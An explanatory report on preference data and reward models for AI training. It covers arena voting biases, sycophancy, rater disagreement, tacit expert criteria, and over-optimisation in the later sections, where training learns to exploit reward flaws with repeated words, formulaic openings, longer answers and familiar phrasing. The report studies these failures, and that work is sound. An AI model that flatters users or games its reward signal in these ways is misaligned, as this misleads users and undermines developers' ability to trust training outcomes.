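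More recent evidence suggests that presentation has a modest effect on each vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. After controlling for the model that wrote each answer and other features of the text, it found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. That would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 53%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

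Small effects can still change a ranking, because models differ consistently in how they present answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and GPT-5.3 rose by 43. However, the adjusted ranking didn't match independent tests of ability any better. Its correlation with one broad index was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw votes. Good answers may be better organised, so the adjustment could have removed quality as well as bias. Bold type mattered much less when people voted after several exchanges with the models. Looks may count for less as people engage with the content, but other explanations are possible because users choose whether to continue.

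Flattery is harder to measure because agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to record whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one won 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. This preference is weak, and some of it was for agreeing with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points.

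Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, contains comparisons by people in five countries. Its gap for the same kind of claim was −2.3, meaning the raters slightly preferred to see the claim challenged. The two datasets differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but ordinary people evidently don't always prefer flattery. One reason may be that these raters weren't judging answers to their own problems.

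Votes probably aren't the main source of sycophancy either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at successive stages of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training increased the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, which concerns a change to the rewards for a model already in use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found no substantial upward trend in sycophancy across models over time. Replacing voters with AI judges may make the problem worse, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges favoured vague and sycophantic answers more than people did.

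### One reward for opposed tastes

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer story A and 40% strongly prefer story B. On a ten-point scale, the larger group values A at 6 and B at 5, while the smaller group values A at 2 and B at 9. The average value is 4.4 for A (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2) and 6.6 for B (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9), so the raters as a group value B more.

Comparisons record only which story each person chose, so A wins 60% of them. To fit this, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the company recruits more people from the smaller group until it makes up 60% of raters, the scores reverse. So when experts and general readers are in the same pool, the mix of raters can determine which group's taste the model learns.

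Reinforcement learning can then make the model write almost only what a small majority prefers. With the penalty described earlier for straying from the starting model, training ideally multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(0.41/β). If the model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. Actual training may stop short of this, but if it gets close, the 40% who prefer B will hardly ever see that kind of story.

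Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model has no information about, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context and raters choose among more than two options, a standard reward model ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

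Suppose we add a dull but competent story, C. The 60% rank the stories A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. 60% of raters prefer A to each of the others, so its average win rate is 60%. For B, the average is 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. B now comes first, although a majority still prefers A to both alternatives and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The ranking therefore depends on which other stories are in the comparisons.

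The majority could put A back on top by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40%, and A would lead with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. People who care how a model behaves might do so, though paid raters may rarely bother.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which barely helps most users and seriously harms a few. They also prove that neither the Borda count nor any other method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons like these, however many it has. Asking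 raters how strong their preferences are would help, but two people who feel equally strongly may give a 9 and a 6, and people who want more influence can exaggerate.

Systematic differences in what people want do more harm than ordinary carelessness. With enough data, carelessness generally cancels out if it affects every option in the same way.

A partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output, which is wide when raters are likely to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range and scored each answer by the low end of its range did so 13% of the time, and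 was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness on ordinary requests. Using the low end makes sense for safety, but in fiction it would tend to mark down stories that some people love and others hate.

### Whose judgement should count?

Experts have the strongest case for overriding users when users can't see what is wrong. A client may be delighted with a legal memo that misses the other side's best argument, and a user may enjoy advice that makes a family quarrel worse. The experts' case is weaker for fiction. If most people enjoy a plainer story more, it is odd to call them mistaken about their own enjoyment. Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers agreed with one another, but nobody has shown that their taste serves other readers better. A company that chooses the experts is also choosing whose taste the model learns.

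This is also the main argument for following users. Readers are the authorities on whether a story bored them or an explanation made sense, and most of what the models write is for them. The objection is that readers usually vote before they know whether advice will turn out well or a story will stay with them, and the Chatbot Arena votes suggest they may reward agreement just when they are wrong. Companies could ask people again weeks later, or ask whether an answer would be good for somebody else, but would get far fewer replies than from a thumbs-up button.

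A third option is to train separate rewards for literary and general readers, or a personal reward for each user. In the example above, giving A to the 60% and B to the 40% has an average value of 7.2 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9), compared with 6.6 for giving everyone B and 4.4 for giving everyone A.

But a reward trained on one person's approval can't easily separate their tastes from their errors. A model should perhaps write long sentences for someone who likes them, but it shouldn't call someone's bad business plan brilliant because they like hearing that. There is some indirect evidence of this danger. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. That experiment changed only the prompt, and training on a single user's approval could easily have a larger effect. One person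 also supplies few ratings, and many of those may reflect a passing mood. Rewards for groups would have more data, but they would be useful only if the groups differ in taste.

The most promising approach is probably to have experts set a minimum standard for everyone on errors and harm, and to use separate rewards for taste above that. This would suit a legal memo, where a missed argument is a fault whatever the client thinks, but the tone can vary. It is harder to apply to fiction, because people disagree about what counts as a fault. The over-explanation that bothered two trained readers may make a passage easier for someone else to follow. To keep these options open, developers need to record who made each judgement and what question they were answering, because pooled votes don't show which group each one came from.

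## How much of an expert's judgement can be written down or learned?

Experts can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to say exactly why. The standards they apply but can't fully put into words are called tacit criteria. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit criteria matter more now that developers train on rubrics as well as comparisons, because a rubric contains only what somebody managed to write down.

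Even detailed rules can leave a lot to judgement. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, describe research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

An expert can pick the better of two stories without explaining the choice, so comparisons can in principle capture judgement that the expert can't put into words. If a model trained on people's choices predicts new choices better than one that scores work against written criteria, the difference in accuracy roughly measures what the criteria leave out.

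### Programs, written criteria and choices

Spangher and colleagues made this comparison in seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used found judgements rather than hired raters. Found judgements are choices people have already made for their own reasons, such as upvotes, acceptances and prizes. The dataset has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks, and they built three predictors for most tasks.

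The simplest predictor uses only computer programs. These work well for tasks such as checking whether a code change makes a failing test pass, but they are crude for fiction. The program for plot structure measures a story's length, counts its paragraphs, and checks whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" (a rough sign of action) stay common after the opening third.

Another predictor adds written criteria. An AI judge, the open model Gemma 4 31B, reads each text and marks every criterion as met, partly met, not met or not applicable. For stories, the most useful criteria included whether the prose can be read aloud without stumbling and whether small tensions keep the reader reading. The predictor learns from people's choices how much weight to give each criterion.

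The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and the choices people made about them, without instructions on what to look for. Spangher and colleagues trained one version on the text alone and combined another with the criteria scores, then used whichever did better.

They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly picked winner, such as a popular story, than to a randomly picked loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

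share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

### Votes on Reddit stories

The gap is clearest for r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. Programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609, adding written criteria raised it to 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Random guessing scores 0.5, so programs and criteria together achieved 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over random guessing.

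One possible explanation is that the researchers hadn't found the right criteria. They searched with four automatic methods, for example by showing an AI model some stories with their votes and asking what set the popular ones apart. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it seemed to be levelling off at about 0.668.

To estimate what a longer search would add, they borrowed a method from ecology. If nearly every animal in a trap belongs to a species that ecologists have already recorded, few species probably remain to be found. Here the "species" are criteria. If the latest round of the search improved the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimated upper limit on further improvement is

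G × μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the latest round added 0.004 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching should add no more than about 0.003. This assumes the search tends to find the most useful criteria first. When Spangher and colleagues cut seven of their searches short at 30 different points, the later improvement stayed within this kind of limit every time.

However, this method can only estimate what the same kind of search would find. The search drew on 53,413 criteria from sources such as online rubrics and professional guidance, along with proposals from AI models. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might supply a criterion that the search missed.

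The full model may also look better than it is, because a model trained on votes can learn anything that predicts them. If horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more votes, the model may learn to favour the first person. Spangher and colleagues searched for such spurious cues and tested their search by planting some. In one test they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the search found the mark.

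They then removed the cues they had found by comparing texts of similar length, deleting things like signatures and links, or subtracting the part of a score that the cues could predict. For stories, subtracting the effect of all 70 identified cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above 0.665.

Most of the other gaps disappeared after this correction. Of the 13 tasks it was applied to, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three: story votes, citations of research papers, and a task about public comments on proposed regulations, where the lead was within the margin of error. Spangher and colleagues argue that the correction is too harsh. A longer story may be better partly because it is longer, so removing everything that length predicts may also remove some real quality. In three tasks, scrambled cues alone, which carried no information, produced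 42–73% of the drop. These objections are fair, but they leave the other ten tasks inconclusive, so the evidence that a large part of preference is unstated comes mainly from the stories and the citations.

Some of what the criteria missed is easy to name. Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria didn't. They judged that roughly a third were notably clear, more than a quarter had a twist or a surprising wider point, and about a sixth stood out for novelty. Yet the researchers' attempts to turn such observations into new criteria closed no more than 0.025 of the gap. An AI judge may fail to recognise a good twist even when the rubric asks for one.

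### Are experts' choices easier to describe?

Spangher and colleagues sorted their tasks by who made the choice. Written criteria captured the largest share of preference where editors, juries or other individuals picked a few winners from a large pool, and the smallest share where a crowd voted. The table gives AUCs for some of these tasks.

| Choice | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Criteria's share |
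|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Reddit jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on Reddit stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance at the ICLR conference | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Papers picked for special presentation | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Articles picked for a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
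| Stories on a best-of list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |

For the best-of list, the criteria matched the full model mainly because neither could predict the editors' choices very well, so the result may be less encouraging than it seems for developers who want to turn expert judgement into rubrics. The list supplied only 404 winning stories, and a model trained on so few might miss what the editors had in common. In general, the criteria captured a larger share of the predictable part of expert preference, but that part was smaller.

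The figures for research papers are also less certain than they look. For papers picked for special presentation, the estimated limit on further improvement was larger than the whole gap, so a longer search might close it. For acceptances, the full model fell below the criteria after the correction for spurious cues. The homepage result is stronger because it comes from about 184,000 articles. However, it concerns news editors, whose work involves defending their choices to colleagues. That practice in giving reasons may make their choices easier to describe.

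The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and keeps changing, so any written version soon goes out of date. Another possibility is that crowds contain groups with different tastes, which a single list of criteria describes badly. The researchers tested this by building separate predictors for subfields in eight tasks, which left the gap for stories almost unchanged (0.126, compared with 0.124 for a single predictor). But they had individual raters' verdicts only for peer review, so in the other fields they couldn't distinguish shared standards from differences between raters.

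Jokes are an exception among the crowd votes. The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to describe, but criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal captured most of what was predictable in the votes. In mathematics, programs that checked correctness were surprisingly poor at predicting which answers people on a forum would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria about clear and complete argument did better.

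### When the criteria and the full model disagree

A gap in AUC matters in practice only if it changes which work ranks first. In 16 tasks, people had picked a winner from a group of texts, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of them, the full model picked the same winner more often than the criteria did. When only one of the two was right about highly cited papers, it was the full model 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For stories, it was the full model only 1.5 times as often.

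Spangher and colleagues also compared the two predictors on AI-written stories. For each prompt, they pooled 18 stories from three AI models with the human-written ones and had both predictors rank them all. On average, the full model's top-ranked story came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. So choosing by the written criteria meant a larger drop in the other predictor's ranking than choosing by the full model did.

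For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. It scored perfectly on escalation and payoff but zero on both criteria for voice. The full model favoured a first-person account with a strong voice and no dialogue. Across all 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to favour escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model tended to favour rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

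Spangher and colleagues conclude that stressing stated criteria displaces the unstated part of preference. That is plausible, but they didn't train a model on either reward, and nobody judged which generated stories were better. Some asymmetry is also expected because the full model can use most of what the criteria measure, plus information the criteria leave out.

### Nine experts describe their standards

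These results concern criteria that AI models proposed or collected. Asking the experts themselves might help. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry rated business proposals based on patents on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, how they assigned scores, and why they had scored certain examples as they did.

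The researchers used this information to adjust a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each expert. They used model editing, which changes selected parts of a model and leaves most of it alone, and then counted how often each edited model gave exactly the same score as its expert. With information about the expert's background only, the models matched 29% of scores on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the average to 26%, with the match falling for seven experts, staying the same for one and rising for one. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples lowered the average further, to 24%.

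Examples of an expert's scores were more useful than descriptions of them. Without any information about the expert, the original model matched 16% of scores. Putting a few scored proposals in the prompt raised this to 27% and improved the match for all nine experts. Fine-tuning on an expert's scores raised it to 33%.

Several things other than experts not knowing their own standards could explain this result. The technique was developed for correcting facts, such as the capital of a country, and may be a poor way to teach a model a scoring policy. A small model may struggle to apply a long description that a stronger one would understand. The experts also answered the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described standards they had since changed or reasons they worked out afterwards. When they rescored some of the proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the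 same, though the rest changed by at most one point.

The edited models matched about a third of scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness and 6% for whether customers needed the product. An expert has to know what already exists to judge whether an idea is new, and neither a proposal nor a list of criteria contains that knowledge. Some of what looks like tacit judgement may therefore be ordinary knowledge that the model lacks.

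### Can reward models learn taste in writing?

If experts can't state all their standards, developers can try to learn them from the experts' choices. But ordinary reward models don't seem to have learned much about good writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of AI-written pieces in English and Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. They removed pieces with factual errors or serious grammatical errors, and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each piece for creative quality, and a pair entered the test only if at least two of three preferred the same piece.

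Four standard reward models picked the preferred piece 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Reward models score as high as 95% on tests where one answer contains an error or breaks a safety rule. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors. The results are consistent with that, but these four models weren't trained on this kind of writing, and one was built for mathematics. Two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, so the average is only approximate.

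In the same study, the best result for a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing was 81.8%, on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models of this type scored between 50% and 63%. General AI judges did not benefit from reasoning. Fourteen of them averaged 53.9%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% without extended reasoning.

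In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model judged stories less accurately when it reasoned first. Their test has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, and the preferred story is the one with more upvotes. They trained reward models on another 43,827 pairs. A standard reward model reached 78% accuracy, and so did one that only named the better story. When a model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. That model learned from reasoning written by another AI model, GPT-4.1, so the explanations may have had little to do with why readers preferred a story.

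Selecting the data carefully made a large difference. Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, so its popularity couldn't be due to having had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the more popular story had been longer in 65% of pairs. Small reward models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered collections levelled off at 65–70%, and one mostly preferred longer stories.

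*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing would give 25%. The best existing reward model scored 49.7%, and several did worse than guessing. They tended to prefer AI-written stories to human ones. The researchers then trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Their best one, built on Qwen3 8B, scored 75.0%, while Qwen3 8B scored 53.5% as a judge before this training.

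| Test | Guessing | Best general AI judge | Best model trained on story choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench (Ying and colleagues), English | 50% | 68.7% | none tested |
| LitBench (Fein and colleagues) | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| StoryRMB (Xia and colleagues) | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

Results from different tests aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that relevant training data matters more than whether a reward model reasons before judging. The standard design, which did badly on WritingPreferenceBench, did as well as any other on LitBench after training on choices between stories.

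What these models learned is less clear. LitBench measures popularity on one forum. In StoryAlign, four AI models voted on most of the preferred stories before people checked the results, so a high score on that test partly reflects agreement with other AI models. Many of the training pairs also rest on the assumption that a human-written story is better than an AI model's rewrite of it. None of these studies tests whether a reward model can learn the taste of a particular group of literary experts, who could supply far fewer examples than popular votes can.

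### Would a better judge close the gap?

The gap between written criteria and the full model depends on which AI judge applies the criteria. A strong model may apply an instruction like "the voice is distinctive" much better than a weak one, so a gap measured with today's judges may not be permanent.

Spangher and colleagues' comparison of judges gives this objection some support. On Reddit stories, programs alone reached an AUC of 0.612. Adding criteria raised it to only 0.619 with the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, but to 0.660 with the strongest, Gemma 4 31B. The criteria were worded the same for each judge, so almost all their value came from the judge's ability to apply them.

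Spangher and colleagues reply that better judges and better wording would not be enough. They reworded each criterion until further changes stopped helping, then projected the results to an ideal judge. Across the tasks they examined, better wording added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Even if both gains applied in full to the stories, the criteria would reach only about 0.75, which is below the full model's 0.79 but slightly above the 0.74 it reaches after the strictest correction for spurious cues. The projection also comes from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters, and frontier models may not follow the same trend.

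LitBench offers another hint that stronger judges can get closer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, picked the preferred story in 73% of pairs without any training on votes. The best trained reward models reached 78%, so its advantage over guessing was 82% as large as theirs. But such a judge isn't limited to the criteria in its prompt. It may have learned some taste in fiction from its training text, and so may be succeeding without anyone having written the standard down. Stronger models also don't always make good judges, as their poor results on the AI safety research proposals showed.

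In a companion study, Spangher and colleagues asked which concepts AI models can explain to each other. One model receives a description of a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and marks which texts fit it. Another model sees only the marked texts and writes the rule it thinks the first model followed. The researchers then apply both descriptions to new texts and check how closely the results match. They tested 1,270 concepts with 14 models of different sizes, and searched for the best description of each concept.

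Models could already pass on 321 of the concepts about as well as they could pass on simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. These concepts were often local features, like how a joke is set up. For another 884, performance was still rising as models became more capable. Many of these concerned a whole text, such as whether a fictional world is consistent. Only 65 levelled off below the standard set by the simple rules. These more often concerned identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes or a persona that a writer keeps up across many works. Adding examples to the descriptions barely helped, and GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than the 14 models in the main experiment, still fell short on all 65.

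This suggests that most criteria will become easier to use as judges improve. It doesn't show that the judges will use them as people do, because one model can pass a rule to another perfectly while both misunderstand what a person meant by it. People also disagree about many of the concepts that models handle well. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 679 of the concepts that models could pass on or were getting better at. In those studies, people agreed poorly on 53% of the concepts, including how much a joke makes people laugh.

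A judge that understands every criterion can also miss qualities that nobody has put on the list. Spangher and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full model's story ratings from the criteria scores, but they could not explain a large part of its ranking, and that part accounted for 85% of the gap. The full model may also improve, since it was small and its accuracy on stories was still rising as the researchers added training data. The gap could therefore widen even as judges get better. The most direct test would be to repeat the story comparison with a frontier model as the judge, a rubric written by fiction editors, and the same editors' choices in place of Reddit votes.

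## What does training do to flaws in the ratings?

A reward model that predicts experts' choices well on a test can still make a model worse when used in training. The test uses ordinary outputs, but training pushes a model toward the outputs that score highest, and some of those score highly only because of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one story in a hundred contains a florid sunset, and the reward model wrongly gives sunsets a bonus. The bonus can affect only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs, so it hardly changes the test result, but a model in training can learn to put a sunset in every story.

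### How selection magnifies an error

Let a story's score be

S = Q + B

where Q is its true quality and B is something appealing but irrelevant, such as length or ornament. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI judges' scores in much the same way, as quality plus bias plus random noise. If Q and B are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of a gain in score that is a real gain in quality is, on average,

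var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(B))

where the variance, var, is the square of the spread. With equal spreads, half of the gain is real. If B has double the spread of Q, its variance is four times as large and only a fifth of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this result. Quality still rises with the score here, just by less than the score suggests.

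That can change if B harms quality, as ornament does when it slows a story down. The expected change in Q for each extra point of S is then

(var(Q) + cov(Q, B)) / (var(Q) + var(B) + 2cov(Q, B))

where the covariance, cov, is the correlation between Q and B multiplied by both spreads. If Q has a spread of 1, B has a spread of 2 and their correlation is −0.6, the covariance is −1.2 and the result is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08. Higher-scoring stories are now slightly worse on average, so harder selection does more harm. With these spreads, the tipping point is a correlation of −0.5.

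The table shows how quality changes when a developer generates 16 or 1,000 stories and keeps the highest-scoring one. The unit is the spread of Q.

| Irrelevant appeal (B) | Change in quality per point of score | Quality gain, best of 16 | Quality gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread as quality, independent | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Double the spread, independent | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
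| Double the spread, correlation −0.6 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

B can enter the score in two ways. The reward model may predict the raters' judgments incorrectly, which a test on new ratings can reveal. Or the raters themselves may be swayed by ornament, in which case a reward model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will get the best possible result on that test and still contain the error.

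### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

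They tried two methods. "Best of n" means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, as in the table above, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score, R, followed these curves:

Best of n: R = d(a − c × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − c × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's. The number a describes the early gains, and c describes how quickly the reward model becomes misleading as outputs grow less like the ones it trained on. With best of n, quality peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

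Larger reward models had a smaller c, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about stronger models, but the study compared only those two sizes.

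The gold model was correct by definition in this experiment, so the curves show only what happens when a reward model fails to copy its raters. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they left out the other source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

### Over-optimisation in stories and counselling

More recent experiments have found similar curves in open-ended writing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a reward model trained on Reddit votes in the LitBench data. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

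The same team trained a counselling model with a reward based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The model's score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, again while the reward rose. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. Replies also grew longer and often ended with a question offering two options. They declined most in how natural and unformulaic they were. AI judges score both benchmarks, so the size of the declines is uncertain, but readers can see for themselves that "galactic" appears in every story. Expert raters evidently don't prevent this kind of failure. A psychologist could reasonably prefer a reply that starts with "Okay" without wanting most replies to start that way.

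*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the 2022 design for fiction. Its gold model learned from votes on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on other pairs. The gold model labelled stories to train smaller AI judges, which then trained a writing model by choosing between new stories.

Judges that reasoned before answering predicted the gold model's judgments more accurately than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model rated the writers trained with reasoning judges lower. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A writer trained for the same time with an untrained version of that judge reached 542. In another experiment, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than the same judge did once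 its accuracy reached 82.3%.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge may be unreliable, because they differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. When a different AI judge compared the best stories from models trained with each kind, it preferred those from the quick judges' models in only 42 of 80 cases. But the finding that a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher fits the sunset example, since a judge's accuracy on ordinary stories is weak evidence of its accuracy on the unusual ones that a model learns to write.

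These experiments also complicate the reassuring result about model size. With reasoning judges, the largest writing model (8 billion parameters) peaked at around step 130, the next largest at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say their data don't establish this.

Using a reward model to choose among a few revisions can still improve writing, and it optimizes against the reward model far less than hundreds of training steps do. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert's edit. Their system then wrote several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to rank them. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores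 differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

### Length and ornament

Longer answers are often better, up to a point, because they contain more information. A reward model trained on the ratings may learn that longer is always better, in which case training makes answers longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues report cases where trained models gave very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

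Developers can correct for length, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell along the same kind of curve as in 2022. A length correction changed how much quality the model achieved for a given amount of drift, but it didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Even when a model can't gain by writing more, it can still exploit other flaws in the ratings.

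Ornament is harder to correct for because it is harder to count. One striking image in a story may deserve a higher score, but the tenth in a paragraph probably doesn't. Comparisons between ordinary stories provide little information about when additional images stop helping.

### How the familiar answer takes over

Raters can also narrow a model's style by preferring what is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias. They treat an answer as typical if a language model finds it probable before preference training. According to Analytics Vidhya, they analysed nearly 7,000 pairs of answers and found that people chose the more typical one about 17–19% more often, even when both were equally correct. They describe the resulting reward as

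r = r_true + τ × ln(p_start)

where r_true is the reward that the answer deserves, p_start is its probability under the starting model and τ is the strength of the bias. With β again as the strictness of the drift penalty, training ideally gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_start^(1 + τ/β) × e^(r_true/β)

Suppose a model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If τ is twice β, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. A mild preference for the familiar almost eliminates the fourth joke, though it is as good as the others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the bias can survive when the reward model estimates people's preferences perfectly, and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

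A preference for familiar prose can be right, since such prose is often easier to follow. A rater might choose the same metaphor in every comparison and be right each time, but it becomes a problem when the model gives that metaphor to everybody. Raters usually judge one pair of outputs at a time, so their choices contain hardly any information about variety across a larger set.

Experiments on fiction show that training on ratings can make a model's stories repetitive. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the writer's rating from the gold model was at its highest. Ye and Benton trained a story writer directly on the scores of their stand-in expert, without a reward model whose errors could affect the training. The scores rose by 39 points out of 100, but with further training the outputs lost their variety, and Ye and Benton had to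 choose by hand where to stop.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many companies compared time to a river. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page.

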